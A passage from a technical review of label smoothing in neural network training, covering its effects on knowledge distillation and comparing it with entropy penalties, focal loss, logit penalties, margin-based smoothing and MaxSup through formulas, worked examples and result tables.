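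The trade-off may not be as strong in much larger models. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that bigger datasets with more classes could weaken it, because finer labels preserve more detail and more of the later tasks would share classes with the original training. They cite two studies where networks pretrained on very large datasets did better on some new tasks with few examples when the last layer had stronger weight decay. They suspect that those tasks shared classes with the pretraining data, but had not tested this.

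## Lost similarity between classes and its effect on distillation

A network can also pass on what it has learned through its output probabilities. In knowledge distillation, a trained network, the teacher, assigns probabilities to a set of inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Engineers use the method mainly to get a small, fast network that is nearly as accurate as a large one. A common form of the student's loss is

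$$L = (1-\beta)\,H(y,p) + \beta\,T^2\,H\big(p^{t}(T),\,p(T)\big)$$

The hard target is $y$, the student's probabilities are $p$ and the teacher's are $p^t$, and $(T)$ marks a softmax at temperature $T$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the teacher's weight relative to the labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of the second term by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying the term by $T^2$ compensates for this. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

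At a high temperature $T$, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. Hinton and colleagues use this to show that, if the student's logits and the teacher's logits each have mean zero, the gradient for the student's logit $z_k$ is approximately proportional to $z_k - v_k$, where $v_k$ is the teacher's logit. The student therefore learns to match all the teacher's logits, including the differences among the wrong classes.

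Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested on handwritten digits how much a student can learn from the differences between the small probabilities a teacher gives to wrong classes. A teacher with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels without regularization, and 74 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities at $T = 20$. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the bias for the class "3" was too low. When they raised it to a value chosen on the test set, the student misclassified only 14 threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

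### A flatter set of probabilities

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cars, trucks, cats and frogs, and one photograph shows a car that looks a little like a truck. A teacher trained with hard targets might give it logits of 12, 6, 0 and 0. A teacher that matches smoothed targets with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the car class a logit 3.61 above each of the other three.

| Teacher | Temperature | Car | Truck | Cat | Frog |
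|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |
| Hard targets | 4 | 0.756 | 0.169 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Smoothed | 1 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Smoothed | 4 | 0.451 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

At a temperature of 4, the hard-target teacher's output shows that this car resembles a truck more than a cat. The smoothed teacher's output gives every wrong class the same probability at any temperature, because temperature only rescales existing differences between logits. At $T = 1$, this output is also exactly the target that label smoothing would give the student without a teacher. Real smoothed networks don't match their targets perfectly, so some differences between the wrong classes survive.

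### Better teachers, worse students

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem when they tried to repeat the digit experiment. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout had a test error of 0.67 percent, and its student had an error of 0.74 percent. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the teacher trained much faster and its error fell to 0.59 percent, but the student's error rose to 0.91 percent.

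The smoothed teacher probably still helped the student, because Hinton and colleagues' network of the same size had an error rate of 1.46 percent without a teacher. The smoothed teacher also trained without dropout, so the experiment changed two things at once. Both students matched their teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature, and gave the hard labels a weight of 0.4.

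A second experiment used CIFAR-10, with a 56-layer ResNet as the teacher and the older and less accurate AlexNet as the student. The student learned only from the teacher's output ($\beta = 1$). Müller and colleagues softened this output either by raising the temperature of a hard-target teacher, up to 16, or by training the teacher with smoothing, with $\alpha$ up to 0.75, and leaving the temperature at 1. To compare the two they used a common scale:

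$$\gamma = \frac{K}{K-1}\times(\text{average probability the teacher gives to wrong classes})$$

With ten classes, a teacher that gives 9 percent of its probability to wrong classes has $\gamma = 0.1$, the same as a smoothed target with $\alpha = 0.1$. Five students were trained at each setting with different random seeds.

Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to $\alpha = 0.6$. But students of the smoothed teachers did no better than a baseline of students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse. Students of the hard-target teacher beat this baseline at every temperature. This comparison matters because label smoothing adds almost no computation, while distillation requires training a teacher first.

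### Measuring what the logits retain

Müller and colleagues attribute these results to the tight clusters that smoothing produces, in which every image of a class has nearly the same distances to the other classes. To test this, they estimated the mutual information between a training image and the teacher's logits, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set and asked how well the difference between the airplane logit and the dog logit identifies which of the 600 images the network received. Random crops and flips move this difference a little each time. Let $y_x$ be the difference for one altered copy of image $x$, $\mu_x$ its average over five copies, and $\sigma^2$ the average squared deviation from those averages. If the scatter is Gaussian, the estimate for $N$ images is

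$$\hat I = \frac1N\sum_{x}\left[-\frac{(y_x-\mu_x)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{x'}e^{-(y_x-\mu_{x'})^2/2\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

If the $N$ images fall into groups of $n$ whose logit differences are indistinguishable, the estimate is about $\log(N/n)$. With $N = 600$, it would be log 600, or 6.4, if every image had a distinct value. If all airplanes shared one value and all dogs another, it would be log 2, or 0.69, which is exactly the information in the label.

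The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then fell slowly, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above log 2, so the smoothed teacher's logits added little to what the labels already contained. But the estimate uses only one pair of logits for images of those two classes, so it doesn't show directly whether the network still represents the similarity between an airplane and a ship.

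### The information bottleneck

Kudo analyzes theoretically what label smoothing discards. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $\hat Y$ a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. The analysis involves a trade-off between $I(\hat Y;Y)$, the information the output contains about the label, and $I(X;\hat Y)$, the information it contains about the input.

If the network is flexible enough and no input carries two different labels, the best trade-offs lie on the line $I(\hat Y;Y) = I(X;\hat Y)$, where all the information the output contains about the input is about its label. Kudo proves that networks that minimize the smoothed loss lie on this line, and that $\alpha$ determines where. With ten equally common classes, the output contains 2.30 nats about the label with hard targets, 1.80 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and none with $\alpha = 1$. Kudo also measured networks trained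 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs, with ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9, and found that they lay on the predicted line for their training images.

This theory doesn't explain why hard-target teachers produce better students, because the best output for hard targets also contains only the label. The outputs of real hard-target networks still show which classes are similar because training stops before the smallest probabilities reach zero. The difference between a probability of one in a million and one in a billion adds almost nothing to $I(X;\hat Y)$, but a high temperature makes it useful to a student. As Kudo notes, the theory covers only the output. A network could in principle keep more detail in its internal layers.

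Smoothing is no longer the best compression when identical inputs carry different labels. Kudo tested this on CIFAR-10H, in which several people labelled each of 10,000 images. Choosing the probabilities for each image directly gave a better trade-off than smoothing could. Kudo thinks this is probably because the uniform distribution ignores similarity between classes. If people disagree about whether a blurred picture shows a cat or a dog, their disagreement is information about the label, and smoothing dilutes it by adding the same probability to every class, including ship and truck.

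Smoothing discards some information that a network is better off without. Kudo also trained one network with hard targets and another with smoothing on handwritten digits surrounded by twelve fragments cropped from the same digit. The two were almost equally accurate, at 97.99 percent with hard targets and 98.05 percent with smoothing. Maps of the regions that influenced the answer showed that the hard-target network responded to the fragments, while the smoothed network responded only to the whole digit.

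### Teachers that still help

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim that smoothing makes a network a worse teacher. They agree that smoothing erases information but doubt that a student needs most of it. Networks rarely confuse a poodle with a fish, so a student gains little from learning how much a particular poodle resembles a fish. Toy poodles and miniature poodles are much harder to tell apart, and in their plots of an ImageNet network, these two clusters were further apart with smoothing than without it. A smoothed teacher can therefore give its student targets that separate the difficult pairs more clearly.

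They measured the erased information with a stability score. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probabilities for image $i$, and $\bar p_c$ the average over the $n_c$ images of class $c$:

$$S = 1-\frac1K\sum_{c}\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|p_i-\bar p_c\|^2$$

The term subtracted from 1 is the variance of the predictions within a class. On ImageNet, smoothing lowered it from 0.3217 to 0.3106 for a ResNet-50, and from 0.3359 to 0.3358 for a ResNet-18. Longer training combined with CutMix lowered it further, to 0.2999 without smoothing and 0.2890 with it.

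These reductions are small, but the score is a weak test of whether a teacher retains class similarity. It uses probabilities at $T = 1$, so differences in confidence dominate it. If one car image gets 98 percent for "car" and 2 percent for "truck", and another gets 98 percent for "car" and 2 percent for "cat", the variance between them is only 0.0002. The variance between a prediction of 98 percent and one of 50 percent is hundreds of times larger. A teacher could therefore lose nearly all the similarity information that distillation uses with little change in its score.

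The distillation results are stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues trained teachers with $\alpha$ at 0 or 0.1, then trained students on the teacher's output alone at $T = 1$, and averaged three runs. On ImageNet the two ResNet-50 teachers were almost equally accurate, at 76.06 percent with hard targets and 76.13 with smoothing. A ResNet-18 student reached 71.82 percent with the smoothed teacher and 71.43 with the other, and a ResNet-50 student reached 77.05 and 76.33. The spread between runs was below 0.1 points.

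On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the teacher trained with label smoothing was 1.6 points more accurate than the one trained without it, and its students gained 1.3 and 1.4 points. The students may have gained only because their teacher was better, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the teacher's accuracy is the main influence on the student. In Müller and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, however, the more accurate teacher had the worse student.

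Students of smoothed teachers also ended training with a much higher loss, which Shen and colleagues interpreted as protection against overfitting. Part of the difference arises because softer targets raise the lowest possible loss.

Label smoothing doesn't always make the teacher more accurate. When Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with many examples of some classes and few of others, smoothing lowered its accuracy from 41.0 to 40.0 percent. On balanced data, the average accuracy gain from smoothing shrank from 0.88 points with 100 classes to 0.16 with 1,000.

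### Temperature and the size of the student

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two sides by varying the temperature. They again compared teachers trained with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, trained the students only on the teacher's output, and averaged three runs. The image teachers were ResNet-50s. MobileNetV2 is a compact network with about a seventh as many weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, or BLEU for English-to-German translation.

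| Task and student | Teacher | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Hard | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| | Smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hard | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| | Smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | Hard | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| | Smoothed | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 67.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Hard | 82.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
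| | Smoothed | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | Hard | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| | Smoothed | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| Translation, Transformer | Hard | 24.9 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| | Smoothed | 25.1 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 6.5 |

At $T = 1$, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in all six settings, though by less than 0.1 points for the ImageNet ResNet-18. At $T = 2$ and $T = 3$, it was clearly worse for the small image students. The ImageNet ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 5 points between $T = 1$ and $T = 3$.

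Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the fall to what they call systematic diffusion. Smoothing doesn't completely erase the similarity between classes, so the teacher still gives other poodles more probability than unrelated classes when it sees a photograph of a standard poodle. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of those similar classes closer to that of the correct class. The student's features for standard poodles then drift toward those for miniature poodles, which undoes the extra separation that smoothing created.

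To measure the drift, they computed the center of each class in the student's features and compared the distances between centers at $T = 1$ and $T = 3$. They divided each distance by the class's total distance to all the classes in the comparison. For ten ImageNet classes, including retrievers and snakes, they used a standard hierarchy of word meanings to choose four similar classes each, and chose twenty dissimilar ones at random.

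On validation images, the relative distance to similar classes fell on average by 3.0 percent in the ResNet-18 student and 0.8 percent in the ResNet-50, while their accuracy fell by 5.0 and 1.2 points. On training images, the drift was about the same in both students, at 1.5 and 1.7 percent. The validation figures fit the explanation, but results from ten classes and two students can't show that the drift causes the errors.

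Smoothed teachers may also distill poorly because raising the temperature flattens their outputs too much. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a teacher that matches the smoothed target has a logit gap of 9.1 between the correct class and each other class, which gives the correct class a probability of 90 percent at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the gap is effectively 4.55, so the correct class gets only 9 percent and the other 999 classes share 91 percent almost evenly. A hard-target teacher with a gap of 15 would still give the correct class 64 percent at $T = 2$. The student of the smoothed teacher therefore spends much of its training matching hundreds of nearly equal wrong logits.

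A large student may do this without much harm, while a small one has to give something up. Hinton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2015 with a teacher trained on hard targets. Students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but a student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

Student size also explains the exceptions in the table. The ImageNet ResNet-50, as large as its teacher, did slightly better with the smoothed teacher even at $T = 3$ and $T = 64$. In translation, a high temperature hurt students of both teachers about equally. Müller and colleagues had warned that translation might behave differently. Its roughly 30,000 word pieces can't all be equally far apart in 512 dimensions. Translation teachers also make many mistakes even on their training data, and a student can learn from those mistakes.

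The two teachers may also need different temperatures, so a practical comparison should use the best one for each. The smoothed teacher's advantage then nearly disappears for small image-classification students. The ResNet-18's best accuracy on birds was 80.9 percent with the smoothed teacher and 80.8 with the hard-target one, and MobileNetV2's was 81.7 and 81.9. The ResNet-50 students still did better with the smoothed teacher, by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.8 on birds. Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend a smoothed teacher with $T = 1$, and these results support that as a safe choice that avoids a search over temperatures.

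Temperature explains Müller and colleagues' result on digits, where the student matched logits, but not their result on CIFAR-10, where smoothed teachers gave no benefit even at a temperature of 1. The CIFAR-10 experiment also used stronger smoothing (starting at $\alpha = 0.15$), only ten classes and a very different student design. Ten classes include few confusable pairs to separate, so the benefit Shen and colleagues describe may be too small to offset the lost similarity information.

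### Newer tests of smoothed teachers

In more recent results, smoothed teachers mostly produce slightly better students than hard-target teachers. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) compared the two in seven pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The smoothed teacher gave the better student in six pairs, by 0.02 to 1.06 points. In the seventh, where a ResNet-50 taught the compact ShuffleNet on CIFAR-100, the student reached 72.5 percent accuracy with the hard-target teacher and 71.7 percent with the smoothed one.

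They also tested teachers trained on targets that can divide the spare probability unevenly among the wrong classes, so that "car" could give more to "truck" than to "frog". These teachers produced the best students in all seven pairs, beating the smoothed teachers' students by 0.01 to 0.94 points. This suggests that smoothing removes something useful from a teacher, even where it improves on hard targets.

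For some tasks, similarities between whole classes may be enough for distillation. Chhabra and colleagues gave the student a fixed table with one set of probabilities per class, taken from the teacher's training, instead of separate probabilities for each image. On CIFAR-100 the result was within 0.5 points of full distillation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes, it was 2.2 to 2.8 points worse, so the details of individual images mattered there. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that how a teacher is trained strongly affects what it can transfer, and that datasets with few classes contain little similarity information.

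### Distillation as learned smoothing

The lost similarity matters only to the extent that distillation depends on it. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argue that much of the benefit comes from soft targets as such. At $T = 1$, with the teacher's weight written as $\alpha$, the student's target is

$$\text{target}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k+\alpha\,p^t_k$$

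This is the formula for label smoothing with the teacher's learned probabilities in place of $1/K$, so label smoothing is distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support the argument. A MobileNetV2 reached 68.4 percent accuracy alone and 71.1 percent with a fully trained ResNet-18 as its teacher. It still reached 70.7 percent when the ResNet-18 had trained for only one epoch and was right on just 15.5 percent of images. Using the smaller MobileNetV2 as the teacher also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy, from 75.9 to 77.3 percent. However, an inaccurate teacher may still be informative, since after one epoch a network may already have learned that trucks look more like buses than like roses.

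For a cleaner test of whether distillation needs class similarity, Yuan and colleagues used an artificial teacher. It gives the correct class a probability of 99 percent and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, so it contains no similarity information. Softened with a temperature of at least 20, this teacher raised MobileNetV2's accuracy to 70.9 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for ordinary label smoothing. For the larger ResNet-18, label smoothing reached 77.3 percent and distillation from a ResNet-50 reached 77.2 percent. The gains from distillation therefore don't need class similarity in these settings, although ordinary label smoothing doesn't always reproduce them.

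Two papers qualify this conclusion. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared label smoothing with distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using different amounts of training data. The two gave similar gains on the full datasets but quite different gains on smaller subsets, where distillation made better use of the data. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that smoothing matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy but didn't make the student's predictions, particularly its mistakes, more like the teacher's. Flattening the teacher's output through smoothing can therefore do more harm when the student has little data or has to behave like its teacher.

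Language models show a similar split. In *Label Smoothing in Disguise?*, Sumit, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on a few thousand examples of Bangla tasks. They trained a two-billion-parameter student to translate into English for ten epochs and measured its word overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the best stopping point and the tenth epoch, the score fell by 0.044 with ordinary training and 0.010 with distillation. With label smoothing and no teacher, it fell by 0.018, 0.017 and 0.009 for $\alpha$ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Averaged over three random seeds, smoothing thus reduced the drop by 77 to 103 percent as much as distillation did.

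Neither method beat ordinary training that stopped at the right time. In a separate question-answering test, a teacher that scored 0.29 lower produced students that scored at most 0.009 lower, though this was one run on one task. Sumit and colleagues conclude that distillation acts mainly as a regularizer in their setting.

With much more data, the teacher's quality did affect the student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, using the best mix of teacher and text for each. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.5 percent. Some teachers smaller than the student also helped, which fits the regularization account. But two of the three weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure. The gains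 mostly grew as the teachers improved, then leveled off or reversed among the strongest teachers.

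## Penalties on the network's own confidence

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the labels, which also shrinks the differences among wrong classes that a student network or a later task could use. A training loss can instead keep the hard label and add a term that grows with the network's confidence. Label smoothing also has this form, since its loss equals the hard-target loss plus $\alpha(z_y-\bar z)$, where $z_y-\bar z$ is the gap between the labelled logit and the average logit. These penalties differ in which logits they act on, how strongly they act, and whether they stop once the gap reaches a set size.

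### Subtracting entropy

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* proposes a confidence penalty based on entropy:

$$L = H(y,p) - \beta H(p),\qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

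Since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p)$, subtracting the entropy from the loss is the same as adding this divergence, apart from a constant. The divergence weights each class by the network's own probability for it and never exceeds $\log K$. Label smoothing instead adds $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, which weights every class equally and has no upper limit.

The entropy term raises the logit of class $k$ with strength $\beta\,p_k(-\log p_k - H(p))$, which is tiny for a class whose probability is near zero. For a photograph of a car with logits of 12 for car, 6 for truck and 0 for cat and frog, smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the cat logit with a constant strength of 0.025, while the confidence penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ raises it with a strength of about 0.000007. The best solution under the penalty still gives all the wrong classes equal logits, but the penalty moves them toward it extremely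 slowly, so it might preserve more of the resemblance between cars and trucks than smoothing does. The transfer study by Kornblith and colleagues did not test this, because the penalty was not among its nine objectives.

The penalty also leads to a different final confidence than label smoothing does. For an example with one certain label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the labelled logit and the others, multiplied by the confidence $p_y$, equals $1/\beta$. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.96 percent, while smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a gap of 4.51 and a confidence of 91 percent. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces the gap to 2.1 and the confidence to 48 percent.

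The best strength $\beta$ varied widely between tasks. In the 2017 experiments it was 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on handwritten digits and on recognizing speech sounds, 2.0 on predicting English text and 2.5 on translation. The best $\alpha$ for smoothing was 0.1 on four of these five tasks and 0.2 on speech sounds. A $\beta$ of 0.1 was the best value only on CIFAR-10, though Roschewitz and colleagues describe it as working well across tasks and later comparisons often use it.

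With tuned strengths, neither method was better overall:

| Task and measure (lower is better, except BLEU) | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 without augmentation, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| English text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Speech sounds, error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |

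The difference on digits is about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. On CIFAR-10 the penalty gave no gain once training included augmented images. Only the language-modeling result clearly favors the confidence penalty.

The paper also describes a version that applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold $\Gamma$, replacing the last term with $-\beta\max(0,\Gamma-H(p))$. The threshold seemed to speed up training but added a second setting to tune. The researchers got comparable results without it in most of their experiments.

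### Giving less weight to easy examples

Focal loss, which researchers first designed for finding objects in images, multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the network gets more confident in the right answer:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^\gamma\log p_y$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. At $\gamma = 3$, the loss is 0.087 for an example with $p_y = 0.5$ and 0.0001 for one with $p_y = 0.9$. The ratio is more than 800, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary loss. Training therefore concentrates on examples where $p_y$ is still low and does little to raise confidence on the rest.

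Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, connect this to entropy. For $\gamma \ge 1$, the factor $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ is at least $1-\gamma p_y$, which gives

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma\log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y + \gamma\,p_y\log p_y \;\ge\; H(y,p) - \gamma H(p)$$

The last step holds because $-p_y\log p_y$ is one term of the entropy, and none of the terms is negative. Focal loss is therefore at least as large as the loss with a confidence penalty of strength $\gamma$, so when focal loss is low, the other loss is low too.

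The two losses still have different minima. With a hard label, focal loss keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1, so it sets no finite target for the logits, though its slope becomes very small much earlier than that of cross-entropy. Focal loss also depends only on $p_y$, so the split of the remaining probability among the wrong classes does not affect it.

When labels are uncertain, focal loss favors confidence well below the true probability. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) studies whether this loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. A two-class calculation shows that it isn't. If a class has a true probability of 90 percent and $\gamma = 3$, the average loss is lowest at a prediction of about 65 percent. Label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ would give 86 percent.

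Mukhoti and colleagues report that networks trained with focal loss were very well calibrated, and that adding temperature scaling gave the best calibration of the methods they compared. A common version of their method sets $\gamma$ to 5 when $p_y$ is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. In later comparisons, focal loss lowered accuracy or at least did not improve it. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 reached 87.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard targets, 87.4 with focal loss and 88.9 with label smoothing, and 63.4, 62.9 and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-100. The spread between runs was 0.5 to 1.4 points, so focal loss was level with hard targets and smoothing was probably better than both.

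### Shrinking the logits

The logit penalty adds the sum of the squared logits to the loss:

$$L = H(y,p) + \beta\sum_k z_k^2$$

The logit penalty, which adds $\beta$ times the sum of the squared logits to the loss, pulls each logit toward zero in proportion to its size, while the smoothing part of the smoothed loss pulls with a constant strength. With ten classes, $\beta = 0.01$ leads to a gap of 4.6 between the labelled logit and the others and a confidence of 92 percent, almost the same as smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$. The two differ more at larger gaps. At a gap of 10, with the labelled logit at 9 and the others at −1, the penalty pulls the labelled logit down with a strength of 0.18 and smoothing with 0.09. At a gap of 20, the penalty pulls with 0.36 and smoothing still with 0.09.

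A stronger pull on outlying examples should gather each class's logits more tightly. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues measured much greater class separation in the features than under label smoothing, at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Linear probes on these features reached 90.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points lower than probes on features trained with label smoothing.

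Beck and colleagues argue that accuracy depends very little on the form of a logit penalty, so they would predict the matching ImageNet scores. Their theory holds the features fixed, so it doesn't cover the differences in transfer. Penalties that perform about equally well on the original task can produce quite different features.

### Acting only beyond a margin

The penalties so far act on an example at any gap. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argue that this is a flaw and propose margin-based smoothing, which leaves small gaps alone:

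$$L = H(y,p) + \lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\;z_{\max}-z_k-m\big)$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. The penalty is zero for every class whose logit is within the margin $m$ of the largest, and grows linearly with the gap beyond $m$.

Liu and colleagues start from the divergence in the smoothed loss, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \bar z - \log K$. The first term lies between $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\max}+\log K$, so the divergence is within $\log K$ of $z_{\max}-\bar z$, the average distance of the logits from the largest one. To this approximation, smoothing is a linear penalty on those distances. It pushes the logits together with the same strength whether the distances are large or small, and if nothing opposed it, all the logits would end up equal. They also place focal loss and the confidence penalty in the same family because both reward high entropy.

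The hard-target part of the loss opposes this pull, and smoothing settles at a gap of 4.51 for ten classes. The margin replaces that balance point with one the engineer chooses. At the settings for CIFAR-10, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $m = 6$, the hard-target part still widens the gap at 6 with a strength of 0.02, but the penalty beyond 6 is much stronger, so the gap stops there, at a confidence of 97.8 percent. Within the margin, the logits of wrong classes can differ without extra penalty, so the truck logit can be 4 below the car logit and the carrot logit 6 below. The hard-target loss still slowly draws the truck and carrot logits together by pushing the truck logit down harder.

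Liu and colleagues compared the losses on images and text. The figures are percentages, with accuracy first and ECE second:

| Loss | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 200 bird species, ResNet-101 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 65.0 / 3.7 | 73.1 / 6.8 | 67.0 / 22.8 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 65.0 / 4.0 | 73.5 / 5.6 | 66.5 / 23.0 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 63.1 / 3.0 | 72.9 / 8.4 | 66.1 / 10.8 |
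| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 65.8 / 3.2 | 74.5 / 5.2 | 67.1 / 8.1 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 64.7 / 1.6 | 74.6 / 2.8 | 67.9 / 5.4 |

The confidence penalty barely changed the ECE on Tiny-ImageNet and 20 Newsgroups, as expected, since its setting lets confidence approach 100 percent. Margin-based smoothing was the best calibrated in every column. But Liu and colleagues chose its margin on validation data, while they ran the other methods at fixed settings, mostly from earlier papers. For the birds, they reused the Tiny-ImageNet margin. The advantage of margin-based smoothing also shrank after temperature scaling. On the birds, its ECE was then 1.7 percent, compared with 2.0 for hard targets and 3.1 for label smoothing.

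In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) later retrained the smoothing methods with three random seeds. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, margin-based smoothing had an ECE of 1.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for label smoothing. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were about level, at 5.0 and 5.4 percent for the ResNet-50 and 6.1 percent each for the ResNet-101. Temperature scaling of the hard-target networks gave a lower ECE on CIFAR-100, at 2.9 percent for the ResNet-50 and 3.1 percent for the ResNet-101.

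Bahavan and colleagues found the reverse order on the bird dataset. With the same kind of ResNet-101, label smoothing gave an ECE of 3.5 percent and margin-based smoothing gave 5.6 percent. With a vision transformer, the figures were 5.4 and 12.4 percent. The researchers used only one seed for each network on this dataset, but the disagreement with the 2021 result still suggests that a margin chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

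Bahavan and colleagues also found that label smoothing and margin-based smoothing both made CIFAR networks worse than hard targets at distinguishing CIFAR images from those of another dataset. The margin reduces some of the underconfidence that smoothing causes, but it doesn't eliminate this problem. Their table is less useful for the confidence penalty and focal loss because those figures come from an earlier paper, and the Tiny-ImageNet ones are identical to the 2021 figures.

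### How MaxSup treats mistakes

The margin limits the network's confidence on examples it classifies easily. MaxSup, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes what the penalty does when the network is wrong. It was presented in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

Zhou and colleagues start from the smoothing term $\alpha(z_y-\bar z)$. The difference between the labelled logit and the average logit equals the average of the differences between the labelled logit and each logit. One can sort these by sign:

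$$\alpha(z_y-\bar z) = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k<z_y}(z_y-z_k)}_{\text{regularization}} + \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k>z_y}(z_y-z_k)}_{\text{error amplification}}$$

The first sum covers the classes that the network ranks below the labelled one. It is never negative, and it lowers confidence in the label. The second sum covers the classes ranked above the labelled one, so it appears only when the network's prediction is wrong. Its terms are all negative, so the loss falls as those wrong logits rise further. Zhou and colleagues therefore call it error amplification and blame it for overconfidence in wrong answers. They also argue that penalizing the labelled logit when the prediction is wrong reduces the variation within each class.

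MaxSup replaces the labelled logit in the penalty with the largest one:

$$L = H(y,p) + \alpha(z_{\max}-\bar z)$$

When the network is right, the largest logit is the labelled class's logit, so MaxSup is identical to label smoothing. When it is wrong, MaxSup penalizes the wrong class that has the largest logit and does not suppress the labelled class. This might also improve how well confidence ranks the answers, but accuracy figures can't show whether it does.

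Suppose there are three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, and the network gives the labelled class a logit of 2 and the wrong classes logits of 3 and 1. The average logit is 2, so the smoothing term is $0.1\times(2-2) = 0$. This is the sum of a regularization part of 0.033 and an error-amplification part of −0.033. The MaxSup term is $0.1\times(3-2) = 0.1$.

The softmax gives the three classes probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The table lists how strongly gradient descent pushes each logit:

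| Loss | Labelled class (logit 2) | Top wrong class (3) | Other wrong class (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | up 0.755 | down 0.665 | down 0.090 |
| Label smoothing | up 0.689 | down 0.632 | down 0.057 |
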